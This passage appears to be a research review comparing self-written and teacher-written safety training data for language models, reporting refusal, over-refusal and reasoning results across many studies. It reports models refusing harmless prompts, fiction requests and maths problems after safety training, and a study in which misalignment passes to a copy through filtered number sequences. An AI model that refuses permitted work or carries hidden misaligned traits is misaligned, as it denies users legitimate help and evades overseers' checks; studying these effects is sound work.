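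Fang and colleagues suggested that OLMo 2 might have done slightly better with self-written data because that data was closer to the model's normal outputs. A clean test would have two writers answer the same prompts with the same kind of safe response, then train copies of one model on each set. Several groups have run similar tests, but each also changed something else, and none used a model's original corpus as the outside text. OLMo 2 had already been trained on its original corpus, so that text was probably much closer to its normal outputs than the outside data was to those of the models in these experiments.

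### Self-written data against a teacher's

Lee and colleagues tested their ThinkSafe method on seven reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Four are from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The other three are DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's output.

Each model answered the prompts in SafeChain, a public collection of 40,000 examples whose original responses came from a larger reasoning model. For harmful prompts, the researchers added a temporary instruction to refuse (refusal steering). They then discarded the responses that Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. These were under 1% of the responses from the larger Qwen3 models but more than 10% of those from the smallest R1-Distill model.

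They also trained the same models on two datasets with responses from other models. These were SafeChain with its original responses and STAR-1, which has 1,000 examples of a large model reasoning about written safety policies. In the table, the number before the slash is a safety score, where lower is better. It averages the harmful-response rates on HarmBench, StrongReject and WildJailbreak and the over-refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The number after the slash is the average accuracy on four sets of maths and science problems.

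| Model | As released | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Self-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 / 45.0 | 45.3 / 39.9 | 41.9 / 41.7 | 29.7 / 44.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 / 64.9 | 37.6 / 60.9 | 25.6 / 65.0 | 17.4 / 64.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 / 74.5 | 31.6 / 73.9 | 20.4 / 74.6 | 5.1 / 77.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 / 76.1 | 29.4 / 78.7 | 15.4 / 78.6 | 4.5 / 78.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 / 53.8 | 45.8 / 53.5 | 47.7 / 52.2 | 42.2 / 57.3 |
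| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 / 69.2 | 38.0 / 69.3 | 38.0 / 68.2 | 29.5 / 69.6 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 / 67.7 | 33.7 / 64.1 | 13.6 / 64.5 | 19.1 / 67.6 |

Self-written data gave the best safety score for six of the seven models. The exception is R1-Distill-8B, whose score was better with STAR-1 (13.59), which it did not write, than with its own data (19.09). The gap is wider on harmful requests alone, where the model's average harmful-response rate was 14.1% with STAR-1 and 24.9% with its own data. The combined scores are closer because the STAR-1 version also refused 12.0% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 1.6% for the version trained on its own data. STAR-1 also reduced the model's reasoning performance more than its own data did.

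Self-written data had a smaller and less consistent advantage in reasoning than in safety. Averaged over the seven models, accuracy was 2.0 points higher with self-written data than with STAR-1, and 2.6 points higher than with SafeChain, but STAR-1 did slightly better on two models. In a further test on Qwen3 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, self-written data kept accuracy within half a point of its starting level, while SafeChain lowered it by about three points.

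The self-written data was more predictable to the models. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B had a perplexity of 1.55 on its own data and 7.35 on STAR-1, or typical token probabilities of about 65% and 14%. Some of the difference comes from the sampling temperature of 0.6, which made the self-written data more predictable than the model's ordinary output. Lower perplexity did not guarantee better reasoning, since Qwen3-1.7B scored 65.0% after training on STAR-1 and 64.4% after training on its own data.

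The datasets also differed in size. Training used five passes over STAR-1's 1,000 examples and three passes over tens of thousands of self-written examples. A separate test suggests that dataset size matters. SafePath, another safety method, trains a model to begin its reasoning with a fixed sentence about safety. Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 20.65 with SafePath's usual 400 examples and 11.50 with the same prompts as ThinkSafe, where lower is safer, so more data might have helped STAR-1 too.

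SafeChain used the same prompts as the self-written data, but its teacher was not instructed to refuse. Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 21.3 when trained on self-written data that was generated without that instruction and filtered by SafeChain's stricter rule. The instruction and the filtering therefore account for about 17 of the 25 points between SafeChain and ThinkSafe, and changing which model wrote the responses accounts for at most about 8.

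The choice of guard model seems to matter much less. Llama Guard 3 both filtered the self-written data and judged the trained models, which could have favoured ThinkSafe. When Lee and colleagues filtered with WildGuard instead and kept Llama Guard 3 as the judge, Qwen3-4B's safety score changed from 5.05 to 4.86.

### Safer responses and more refusals of harmless prompts

An independent comparison of SafeChain data and ThinkSafe's self-written data found a drawback that had not shown up on XSTest. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained five models on each kind of data, with prompts from the same source. (The "safety tax" is the loss of reasoning ability that safety training can cause.) They measured over-refusal on both XSTest and WildBenign, the harmless prompts from WildJailbreak. Each table cell gives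 the SafeChain result first and the self-written data result second.

| Model | Harmful-response rate | WildBenign prompts refused | Reasoning and coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 46.7% / 19.0% | 3.0% / 24.4% | 39.1% / 44.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 40.5% / 13.8% | 0.8% / 7.6% | 66.3% / 67.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0% / 1.1% | 0.6% / 14.9% | 84.3% / 83.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 51.1% / 42.0% | 3.0% / 27.0% | 59.8% / 57.6% |
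| R1-Distill-8B | 34.4% / 10.0% | 1.6% / 14.6% | 69.5% / 71.1% |

All five models gave fewer harmful responses when trained on self-written data, by 24 points on average, but they also refused many more harmless prompts. On WildBenign, the over-refusal rate was between 7.6% and 27.0% with self-written data and between 0.6% and 3.0% with SafeChain. On XSTest, it never rose much above 5% with either kind of data. Lee and colleagues measured over-refusal only on XSTest, so they could not have seen the problem.

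A model that has learned to refuse anything resembling a jailbreak would produce both results. The instruction to refuse is a plausible cause, because only the self-written responses were produced with it. A teacher given the same instruction might have written data with the same strengths and weaknesses.

Self-written data improved accuracy over SafeChain for only three of the five models, and the average gain was one point. Fu and colleagues trained each version once, so a difference of that size could be chance. (They also disagree with Lee and colleagues about who wrote SafeChain's responses. They name a 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, while Lee and colleagues name the full DeepSeek-R1. Either way, the writer was a larger model than any of those being trained.)

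The training method also affects how much ability a model keeps. Lee and colleagues trained their ThinkSafe models with LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. After training on self-written data, the models' accuracy ranged from 1.0 point below to 3.5 points above where it started. Fu and colleagues retrained all the weights, and all five of their models lost accuracy with self-written data, by between 0.7 and 7.4 points. The two groups used partly different tests, but the contrast suggests that LoRA, as well as the source of the data, helped the ThinkSafe models keep their abilities.

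### When similar models exchange data

The effect of which model writes the responses is easier to isolate when both writers are instructed to refuse. Lee and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B this instruction, then trained each model on the other's responses. The two models are similar in size, so neither had the usual advantages of a large teacher.

R1-Distill-1.5B's safety score improved by 14.3 points when it trained on Qwen3-1.7B's responses, compared with 8.0 points when it trained on its own. Qwen3-1.7B was the safer model as released (35.3 against 50.2, where lower is safer), which may explain why its responses were better training data. If similarity to the model's own writing mattered most for safety, R1-Distill's own responses should have produced the larger improvement.

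Reasoning showed the opposite pattern and got worse in both models when they trained on each other's data. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell by 22.6 points with R1-Distill's data, compared with 0.5 points with its own. That left it at about 42%, well below the 53.8% that R1-Distill-1.5B scored as released, so the loss was more than the effect of copying a weaker reasoner. R1-Distill lost reasoning ability even though Qwen3-1.7B was the better reasoner. An exchange between Qwen3-8B and R1-Distill-7B had the same result, with reasoning losses in both models and a safety gain for R1-Distill.

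Larger teachers from a model's own family did less damage. Lee and colleagues trained the smallest Qwen3 and R1-Distill models on data written by larger models in the same family, again with the instruction to refuse. Data from the 8-billion-parameter model improved both safety and reasoning in R1-Distill-1.5B, although the small model's own data improved reasoning more for each point of safety gained. Qwen3-0.6B became safer but reasoned somewhat worse, whether the data was its own or a larger model's. Models in a family often share training data and phrasing, so a larger model's text may differ only slightly from what the smaller one would write.

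Another comparison in which both writers followed the same procedure had a less dramatic result. *SHARD* (Manoranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) aims to train models to give safe, useful answers to sensitive questions instead of refusing them. A model rewrites each question to bring out a legitimate purpose, then improves its original answer with that purpose in mind. The researchers trained each of seven models on its own improved answers and, for comparison, on answers that the much larger Qwen3.5-122B produced by the same steps. Training on self-written answers was competitive with training on Qwen's, and sometimes better. However, the study mainly measured helpfulness, and the training data contained few flat refusals, so the result provides little evidence about which source best protects a model's refusals.

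### Rewording other people's data

Researchers can ask a model to reword an existing answer rather than write a new one. This changes the wording while keeping the content roughly fixed, so it tests closeness better than comparing two unrelated datasets.

In *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-2-7b-chat ordinary task instructions with their reference answers and asked it to write its own responses, using the references as a guide. For maths problems, they kept the new response only if it reached the same final answer as the reference. They then fine-tuned the model on either the original or the reworded data, neither of which contained safety examples.

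Before fine-tuning, the model responded safely to 99.8% of plain harmful requests and to 88.9% of those with an added string of text meant to defeat its refusals. These are the rates afterwards:

| Fine-tuning data | Plain requests, original data | Plain requests, reworded data | Jailbreak, original data | Jailbreak, reworded data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 81.7% | 96.4% | 26.5% | 72.7% |
| Alpaca | 86.5% | 96.2% | 52.7% | 86.2% |
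| GSM8K (maths) | 82.1% | 87.1% | 54.8% | 65.6% |
| OpenFunctions (software tools) | 98.3% | 99.2% | 87.3% | 94.4% |

Rewording prevented much of the loss of safety without hurting the skill being trained. On GSM8K, accuracy was 34.4% after training on reworded solutions and 31.9% after training on the originals. The safety benefit also appeared in Llama-2-13b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and when the researchers retrained all the weights of the 7-billion-parameter model. As they raised the share of reworded examples, safety, maths and general helpfulness all improved.

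This is good evidence that training on text the model didn't write can damage refusals, but it concerns the new task's data. In the simplified model of refusing and complying, rewording that data weakens the force that pushes refusals down. The evidence doesn't show that rewording the safety data would strengthen the force that pushes them back up.

The rewording may also have changed the content of the answers, since Llama-2-7b-chat is cautious and could have added warnings or refusals that the originals lacked. Yang and colleagues also scored safety by searching for stock refusal phrases. A model trained on its own text is likely to keep its usual phrases, while one trained on other text may refuse in different words and be marked unsafe.

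In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) had s1.1-7B, a reasoning model, reword three datasets of safe reasoning and responses. They asked it to express each piece of reasoning "in your own words" and each answer naturally. They kept the original if the result ran past 5,000 tokens or contained comments about the rewriting task. As released, s1.1-7B averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful prompts.

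| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, reworded | Safe responses, original wording | Safe responses, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |

Here the benefit was almost entirely in reasoning. Rewording preserved 30.2 points of accuracy with DirectRefusal and 21.2 with R1-ACT, but only 3.4 with STAR-1. The rate of safe responses stayed the same or fell slightly, mostly on WildJailbreak's disguised requests, where DirectRefusal's rate dropped from 98.8% to 91.2%. With a 32-billion-parameter version of the model, it dropped from 91.6% to 82.0%. The one clear safety gain was on prompts from BeaverTails, scored by a different judge, where rewording STAR-1 cut harmful responses from 17.1% to 4.8%.

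Training on ten STAR-1 examples in their original wording raised the rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 98.2%. This may explain why the wording had so little effect on safety. If a model can learn to refuse from ten examples it didn't write, more familiar wording can't improve safety much further. However, the released model answered every harmless XSTest prompt, and after training on those ten examples it answered only 30.2% of them.

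Xie and colleagues argue that the shift away from a model's natural outputs causes the loss of reasoning. When they raised the share of reworded examples in a 600-example set from none to all, accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4%. This experiment changes the training data directly, so it is fairly strong evidence that rewording helps. Their evidence that distance from the model's natural outputs causes the loss is weaker. They measured how closely the trained model's answers to maths problems resembled the original model's, but not how far the training data was from the model's natural outputs. A model that has lost the ability to solve problems will give different answers, so similarity and reasoning ability would be correlated whatever caused the loss.

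The training also used an unusually high learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 25 times the peak rate that Fang and colleagues used. When Xie and colleagues trained the model on DirectRefusal in its original wording with a lower rate and QLoRA, a memory-saving form of LoRA, its reasoning didn't get worse. But its safety didn't improve either, and its scores on three safety tests exactly matched the released model's, as if the training had had no effect. Under the same settings, the reworded data raised the rate of safe responses to 98.7%, again without a loss of reasoning. Familiar wording may therefore make refusals easier to learn when training can change the model only a little, although a single run is weak evidence.

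### Preference pairs from one writer or several

The strongest claim that self-written data improves safety comes from *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used a different kind of training. Its method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected responses. The researchers gave six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some general and safety training. They then used DPO to train each model on 10,000 pairs with prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF.

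Only the source of the pairs varied. When one or more models supplied several candidates, a reward model scored them and picked the best and worst. GPT-4o then judged each trained model's responses to 100 harmful requests, and the researchers counted only those with the worst possible rating as harmful. These are the rates averaged over the six models:

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful-response rate |
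|---|---|---|
| Best of the model's own | Worst of the model's own | 14.3% |
| Best from a pool of 11 models | Worst from the same pool | 22.2% |
| The dataset's chosen response | The dataset's rejected response | 25.7% |
| Best from a pool of 6 similar-sized models | Worst from the same pool | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o | The model's own | 53.8% |
| A larger open model | The model's own | 54.8% |
| The dataset's chosen response | The model's own | 56.5% |

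All six models gave the fewest harmful responses after training on entirely self-written pairs. For some models, the difference was too small to be reliable with 100 test prompts. Qwen-2-7B, for example, gave harmful responses to 27% of the prompts after training on its own pairs and to 30% after training on pairs from the 11-model pool.

Closeness to the model's own text can't explain the whole ranking. Two of the conditions used the same chosen responses, taken from the dataset. The harmful-response rate was 25.7% when the rejected responses also came from the dataset, and it more than doubled when the model wrote the rejected responses, even though half of the text was then the model's own.

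Wang and colleagues attribute this to a shortcut. If the chosen responses always come from one writer and the rejected ones from another, a model can tell them apart by style, regardless of safety. A simple classifier separated GPT-4o's responses from the models' own almost perfectly, and the training loss on those pairs fell close to zero within a few steps. Another possible cause is that nobody checked whether the model's own response was actually worse. Some rejected responses may have been good refusals, which the training then made less likely.

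Ordinary supervised fine-tuning has no rejected responses, so neither problem can arise there. The experiment is therefore a reason for caution about mixing writers within a pair, but it gives little evidence that self-written refusals work better as replay.

Wang and colleagues' results can't show whether self-written safety data preserves general ability. They ran five tests of knowledge and common sense on separate models trained with general prompts, and the source of the training pairs made almost no difference. They did not report how the safety-trained models performed on these tests.

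The results depended heavily on the choice of judge. When Wang and colleagues counted refusal phrases instead of using GPT-4o, the pool of 11 models did at least as well as self-written pairs for every model. After Mistral-7B-v0.3 was trained on its own pairs, 68% of its responses lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4o gave only 3% the worst rating. Many of the other responses without a refusal phrase may have been safe, or too muddled to help an attacker. This is also a reason for caution about the phrase-matching scores of Yang and colleagues.

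### Style, length and the format of reasoning

The format of a response can matter as much as who wrote it. The model being trained still wrote all the responses, but Lee and colleagues removed the written reasoning from its refusals and left it in its answers to harmless prompts. R1-Distill-7B's safety score worsened from 29.5 to 44.4, erasing its improvement over the released model. Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, almost as large a drop as Qwen3-1.7B had in the exchange with R1-Distill. Qwen3-0.6B, however, became slightly safer without the reasoning.

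Format may also explain much of the benefit of rewording. DirectRefusal pairs every harmful prompt with a short, fixed piece of reasoning, and R1-ACT follows a rigid three-step structure. Training on either could teach a reasoning model to stop thinking early, even about maths. When the model rewords these passages, they become less repetitive and probably longer. STAR-1 already contains full and varied reasoning, so rewording changes mostly the style. Xie and colleagues found that rewording it gained only 3.4 points, which is perhaps the best available estimate of the benefit of familiar wording alone.

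Response length could also have distorted their reasoning scores. They allowed 5,000 tokens for the reasoning and final answer together, and reasoning models often need more. The released s1.1-7B scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 57.4%. Many of s1.1-7B's answers probably hit the limit. Under such a limit, a dataset that changes how long a model thinks can change its score without changing its ability.

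Of these researchers, only Wang and colleagues tested the superficial differences one at a time. They started with pairs that combined the dataset's chosen responses with a model's own rejected responses, which had led to a harmful-response rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after matching the average lengths of chosen and rejected responses, 60% after removing stray formatting, and 53% after keeping only pairs whose responses were equally relevant to the prompt. None of these differences explains the failure, so the models were presumably responding to subtler features of style.

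A difference in reasoning format can't explain the OLMo 2 result, because the model's own refusals and the GPT-written refusals in its original corpus are all ordinary chat responses without a long chain of reasoning.

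## Revised responses and the faults a model passes to itself

When a model writes its own safety data, the data contains the model's mistakes. Fang and colleagues had each model replace its unsafe responses with refusals before training, and they suggest this is one reason self-written data did slightly better than OLMo 2's original corpus. Revision had a very large effect on Llama 3, but for OLMo 2 it explains at most about half of the self-written data's very small advantage.

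### How unsafe responses become refusals

After the model answers its own requests, WildGuard checks each request together with its response. If WildGuard labels a response unsafe, Fang and colleagues send the request back to the same model with two sentences added: "The above request is harmful. Please refuse it." The new response replaces the old one in the dataset. The training example leaves out the added sentences, so the model learns to refuse without them.

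"Revision" is a loose name for this, because the model doesn't see its first answer. It writes a refusal from scratch, even if most of the first answer was harmless.

Fang and colleagues call the requests that led to unsafe responses "difficult" and the rest "easy". Difficult requests usually make up less than 10% of the data, but half of the safety examples come from them when the model has produced enough. A GSM8K run uses about 717 safety examples, so about 358 would be difficult, compared with about 70 at most in a random sample. A very safe model may not produce 358 difficult requests. If WildGuard flagged 1% of 10,000 responses, only 100 would be available.

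### What revision did for Llama 3 and OLMo 2

To measure the effect of revision, Fang and colleagues also trained models on self-written data in which they either left unsafe responses unrevised or removed them. The table gives harmful-response rates averaged over the five tasks and four test sets, with the average standard deviation between runs in brackets.

| Safety data | Llama 3 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
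| None | 6.28% (0.25) | 0.95% (0.05) |
| Filtered requests, all responses kept | 5.99% (0.93) | 0.57% (0.06) |
| Unsafe responses excluded | 4.99% (0.85) | 0.55% (0.05) |
| Unsafe responses revised | 0.58% (0.28) | 0.50% (0.05) |

Llama 3 gained almost nothing from its own data when the unsafe responses stayed in. Excluding them helped by one point, which is close to the normal variation between runs. The rate was still above the released model's 3.73%, so Llama 3 ended up less safe than it started. Revising the responses brought the rate far below 3.73% and reduced accuracy only slightly. Llama 3 scored 1.9 points lower on GSM8K with revision than with exclusion, and the other four tasks differed by less than half a point.

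OLMo 2's own data, by contrast, was already as good as the original corpus without any revised responses (0.55% against 0.60%). Revision lowered the rate by another 0.05 percentage points, about the size of the variation between runs. On MedQA, the rate was slightly higher with revision (0.47%) than with exclusion (0.44%).

The difference between the two models makes sense because revision can only correct mistakes that a model makes. OLMo 2 rarely answers harmful requests, so there were few unsafe responses to replace.

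### Several changes at once

Excluding unsafe responses also removes the difficult requests that prompted them. Revision restores those requests and pairs them with refusals, and the sampling rule gives them far more weight than they had in the original data. Any of these changes could make a model safer.

In a simplified case where a model can only refuse or comply, and every safety example is a refusal, each example pushes the model towards refusing by an amount equal to the probability that it would have complied. If the model refuses easy requests 99% of the time and difficult ones 20% of the time, an example of refusing an easy request pushes it by 0.01, and an example of refusing a difficult one pushes it by 0.80.

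| Safety data | Share of difficult requests | Average push towards refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses excluded | 0% | 0.01 |
| Revised, at their natural frequency | 10% | 0.089 |
| Revised, making up half the data | 50% | 0.405 |

In this example, revising the responses makes the push about nine times as strong, and the extra weight on difficult requests multiplies it by another four or five. The real proportions could be quite different. Fang and colleagues did not test revised responses at their natural frequency, so their results can't separate how much of Llama 3's improvement came from the refusals themselves and how much came from repeating the difficult cases so often.

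A refusal of the same difficult request by GPT-4o would push the model in the same direction, so none of this depends on the model having written the refusals. The developer does need the model's failures, because they show which requests to include. Part of the benefit of revision therefore comes from testing a model and training it on what it got wrong, which a developer could also do with prompts from the original corpus.

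Revision also worked on requests unlike those the model had written. The released Llama 3 gave harmful responses to 10.50% of WildJailbreak's prompts, many of which disguise their purpose. That rate fell below 1% in the first half of training on GSM8K with revised data. The model may have learned to recognise harmful requests more reliably, or it may have become more likely to refuse anything that looked suspicious. Only a test with harmless prompts could distinguish these explanations, and Fang and colleagues did not run one.

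### Why filtering keeps the easy requests

Lee and colleagues found an even weaker effect of filtering when they left refusal steering out of ThinkSafe. The released Qwen3-8B had a safety score of 19.6, where lower is better. Training it on its own filtered responses, written without the instruction to refuse, raised the score slightly to 21.3, while training it on steered responses lowered the score to 4.5.

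The score improved only on harmful requests. With steering, the harmful-response rate fell from 35.1% to 9.1% on HarmBench and from 38.4% to 7.4% on WildJailbreak. Over-refusal on XSTest, which the score also counts, rose from 0.4% to 1.2%. Fu and colleagues found much more over-refusal on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts.

The comparison is not a pure test of steering, because the filtering rules differed too. For the unsteered data, Lee and colleagues sampled five responses to each prompt and kept the prompt only if Llama Guard 3 accepted all five. For the steered data, they sampled one response and kept it if the guard model accepted it. If the guard accepts a response with probability α, a prompt survives the stricter rule with probability α⁵:

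| Chance that one response is safe | Prompt survives if one of one must be safe | Prompt survives if all five must be safe |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 77% |
| 50% | 50% | 3.1% |
| 20% | 20% | 0.03% |

Suppose half of the prompts are in the first row and half in the second. Under the stricter rule, 96% of the surviving prompts come from the group that the model already handles well, compared with about 66% under the single-response rule. The stricter rule therefore removes nearly all of the difficult prompts. A steered comparison with the same stricter rule, or an unsteered one with the single-response rule, would have shown how much of the 17-point gap was due to the instruction.

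Steering keeps the difficult prompts because the model refuses almost all of them once it has the instruction. Llama Guard 3 rejected 0.16% of Qwen3-8B's steered responses to harmful prompts. The prompts came from the same collection as the WildJailbreak test, where the released model gave harmful responses 38% of the time. Lee and colleagues take this kind of result as evidence that a model can often recognise harm even when it complies. Cao and colleagues similarly found that models with weakened refusals still distinguish harmful requests internally.

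The wording of the instruction matters somewhat. Lee and colleagues tried four versions on Qwen3-0.6B. Telling the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse worked about equally well whether the instruction came before or after the prompt. The version placed after the prompt is almost identical to the one in GR-SAP. Asking the model to assess the risks first, or to examine the user's intent, led to noticeably more harmful responses after training. Reasoning accuracy was about the same with all four.

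### When refusing is the mistake

Revision works only as well as the choice of which responses to revise. Fang and colleagues illustrate the need for revision with a response in which Llama 3 agreed to write a vivid murder scene for a crime novel. They present the response as a safety failure that could weaken the model's refusals if it stayed in the training data.

Many people would call a novelist's request for a murder scene ordinary. Such scenes are common in published fiction, and describing one gives nobody the means to kill. If WildGuard flags the response, the revised example teaches the model to refuse the novelist, and the sampling rule then makes such examples more frequent. Suppose WildGuard flags 5% of responses and a third of those flags are false alarms. The false alarms make up under 2% of the original data, but about 17% of the safety examples if half of those examples come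 from flagged requests.

Another debatable example comes from Mistral, which wrote a request for a passage ridiculing a specific individual, then answered it with an insulting portrait of "a certain Mr. Foolishman". A refusal would be right if the target were a real person, but Mr. Foolishman appears to be invented.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can also start refusing harmless ones that share some of their wording. Xue and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful training prompts as harmless ones, keeping the harmless parts of the originals. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 already modified to remove its refusals. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewordings before fine-tuning and all of them after training on refusals alone.

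Adding ordinary instruction data from Alpaca only partly reduced the problem. Even when refusals had just a fifth of the weight in training, the model refused 71% of the rewordings and 45% of a looser set that dropped many of the original details. The model also refused 96% of GSM8K's maths problems after one of the runs that included Alpaca.

Harmless examples that resembled the harmful ones worked much better. Xue and colleagues replaced about 22,000 Alpaca examples with 248 answers to harmless prompts based on the rewordings. The model then refused 1% of the maths problems, and its refusals on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that seem unsafe, fell from 99.9% to 59.2%. It also became somewhat less safe, failing to refuse 8.0% of the harmful requests in SORRY-Bench, up from 1.4%.

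These results come from a model that had to learn refusal almost from nothing, and Xue and colleagues identified refusals by searching for keywords. A model like Llama 3 needs a much smaller correction. Still, GR-SAP also trains on refusals without similar harmless requests, which is what caused trouble here. The maths problems or multiple-choice questions in the rest of its training data would do little to teach a model that it may write crime fiction.

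### Constitutional AI and a gentler kind of revision

Having a model correct its own harmful answers goes back at least to Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022). In one example from the paper, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained to be helpful recommends an app for doing so.

The next step is to ask the model to criticise its own answer. According to *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, each criticism uses a principle picked at random from a written list. The model then rewrites its answer in light of the criticism and the principle. Anthropic fine-tuned a model to produce the rewritten answer when given only the original prompt. A second stage used reinforcement learning, with a model as the judge.

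In Anthropic's method, the model sees its first answer when revising it, so it can keep the useful parts. For example, it could make a murder scene less graphic without removing the murder. Anthropic also aimed to have the assistant explain its objections rather than respond evasively, whereas GR-SAP instructs the model to give only a refusal. GR-SAP is simpler and its results are easier to check, but it lacks this flexibility.

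*Constitutional AI* reports that crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to earlier ones trained with people's judgements of harmfulness. This is encouraging for model-written feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of revision, because the assistant had also been through reinforcement learning. The paper's instructions also told crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, which favours a method designed to avoid evasion. The earlier assistants differed in who judged the responses, so the comparison provides no evidence about human-written refusals. It also didn't test whether the assistant stayed safe through later fine-tuning.

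### Models with little safety to draw on

Revision and steering both depend on the model being able to refuse properly when told to. Lee and colleagues warn that base models, which have had no safety training, may not be able to do this. Among the models they tested, R1-Distill-1.5B was the least safe at the start and improved the least. Llama Guard 3 rejected 12.9% of that model's steered responses to harmful prompts, and training on the rest improved the model's safety score only from 50.2 to 42.2 (lower is safer).

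However, a base model can write useful safety data if it gets a few examples to follow. Xu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Positive and Toxic Samples for Dual Safety Self-Alignment of LLMs*, tested this with a method called PT-Align on the base version of Llama-2-13B, which had not been through Meta's chat training. The model wrote harmful requests on ten subjects, then wrote a safe response and a deliberately toxic one to each request. This produced 16,020 sets, each containing a request and its two responses.

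The training raised the probability of the safe responses and lowered that of the toxic ones. The model's harmfulness score fell from 2.21 to 0.30, compared with 0.52 for Meta's own chat version. Training on the safe responses alone gave 0.43, so most of the improvement did not depend on the toxic ones. It also seemed to make the model less helpful, lowering its helpfulness score from 81.4% to 76.3%, but that is a difference of only three questions out of 59.

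However, Google's Gemini wrote the ten sample requests and six sample responses that the base model imitated, and the researchers wrote the opening of the rules for safe and toxic answers, which the model completed. In one published example, the trained model's refusal begins "As an AI language model", a stock phrase of earlier chatbots. The base model must have picked it up from Gemini's examples or from chatbot text in its pre-training data. Self-written data can therefore contain habits from other models.

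PT-Align also shows that the same technique can make a model harmful. A model that can write refusals on request can also write toxic answers, and a developer who mixed up the two sets would train the model to give the toxic ones.

### Errors the guard model misses

A guard model can also miss a harmful response, which then stays in the data as an example of safe behaviour. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that this could teach a model subtle faults.

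Fang and colleagues compared two guard models, whose labels differ most for the models whose responses need the most revision. On the same Mistral responses to BeaverTails prompts, WildGuard labelled 31.4% unsafe and Llama Guard 3 only 8.9%. Llama Guard 3 therefore labelled safe more than two thirds of the responses that WildGuard flagged, or at least 22 in every 100 responses overall. Revision would replace nearly a third of such responses if WildGuard selected them, but fewer than a tenth if Llama Guard 3 did.

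It isn't clear which of the two guards is more accurate. For OLMo 2 this hardly matters, since both flag under 1% of its responses. Mistral's large improvement is harder to interpret. Because WildGuard was also the judge, part of the improvement may come from Mistral learning to avoid what WildGuard flags.

### Less varied text

A model trained on text from a single model tends to produce less varied output. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, tested this with general instruction data. They had language models write new answers to the questions in Dolly, a dataset whose original answers were written by people. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the human answers, on answers from one Llama model, or on answers from four models of different families. When the single source was the model being trained, the data was self-written.

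They measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' answers were to the original model, using perplexity:

| Training answers | 8-billion model | 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Self-written | 1.26 | 1.15 |
| Four models of similar size | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| People | 2.68 | 2.41 |

Training on self-written answers made both models slightly more predictable, and the scores varied less from one answer to the next. The sampling settings probably contributed, since Schaffelder and Gatt generated the answers at a temperature of 0.7 and left out the least likely words. One round of training had a small effect, but repeated rounds, in which each version learns from the one before, could narrow a model's output further.

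Uniform wording may not matter much for refusals, since a refusal to help with a bomb doesn't need many phrasings. A lack of variety in the requests is more worrying, because the model can only be trained to refuse using the requests it generates. If it has no information about a certain scam or drug, it will probably not generate a request about it, and revision can't correct a failure that doesn't appear in the data.

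Schaffelder and Gatt also found that self-written data does not reliably protect safety. They gave the fine-tuned models harmful questions combined with jailbreaks and looked for answers that were both harmful and high-quality. Of the four versions compared, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own answers produced 36.3% of these. The version trained on human answers also gave many harmful responses, but more of them were too poor to be useful.

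This seems to conflict with the results of Yang and colleagues, whose models kept more of their refusals when trained on reworded task data. The two studies used different models, prompts and judges. Yang and colleagues also looked for refusal phrases, while Schaffelder and Gatt scored how harmful and how good each answer was. Self-written training data may help preserve a model's ability to write well along with its refusals, so that when a jailbreak succeeds, the answer is more dangerous.

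### Traits carried by unrelated text

Checking the content of self-written data may not be enough to remove a fault. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12%.

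Misalignment, a more serious trait, was passed on in the same way. Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, which also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They had it write numbers, removed any with sinister associations, such as 666, and trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, while models trained on numbers from a normal model almost never did.

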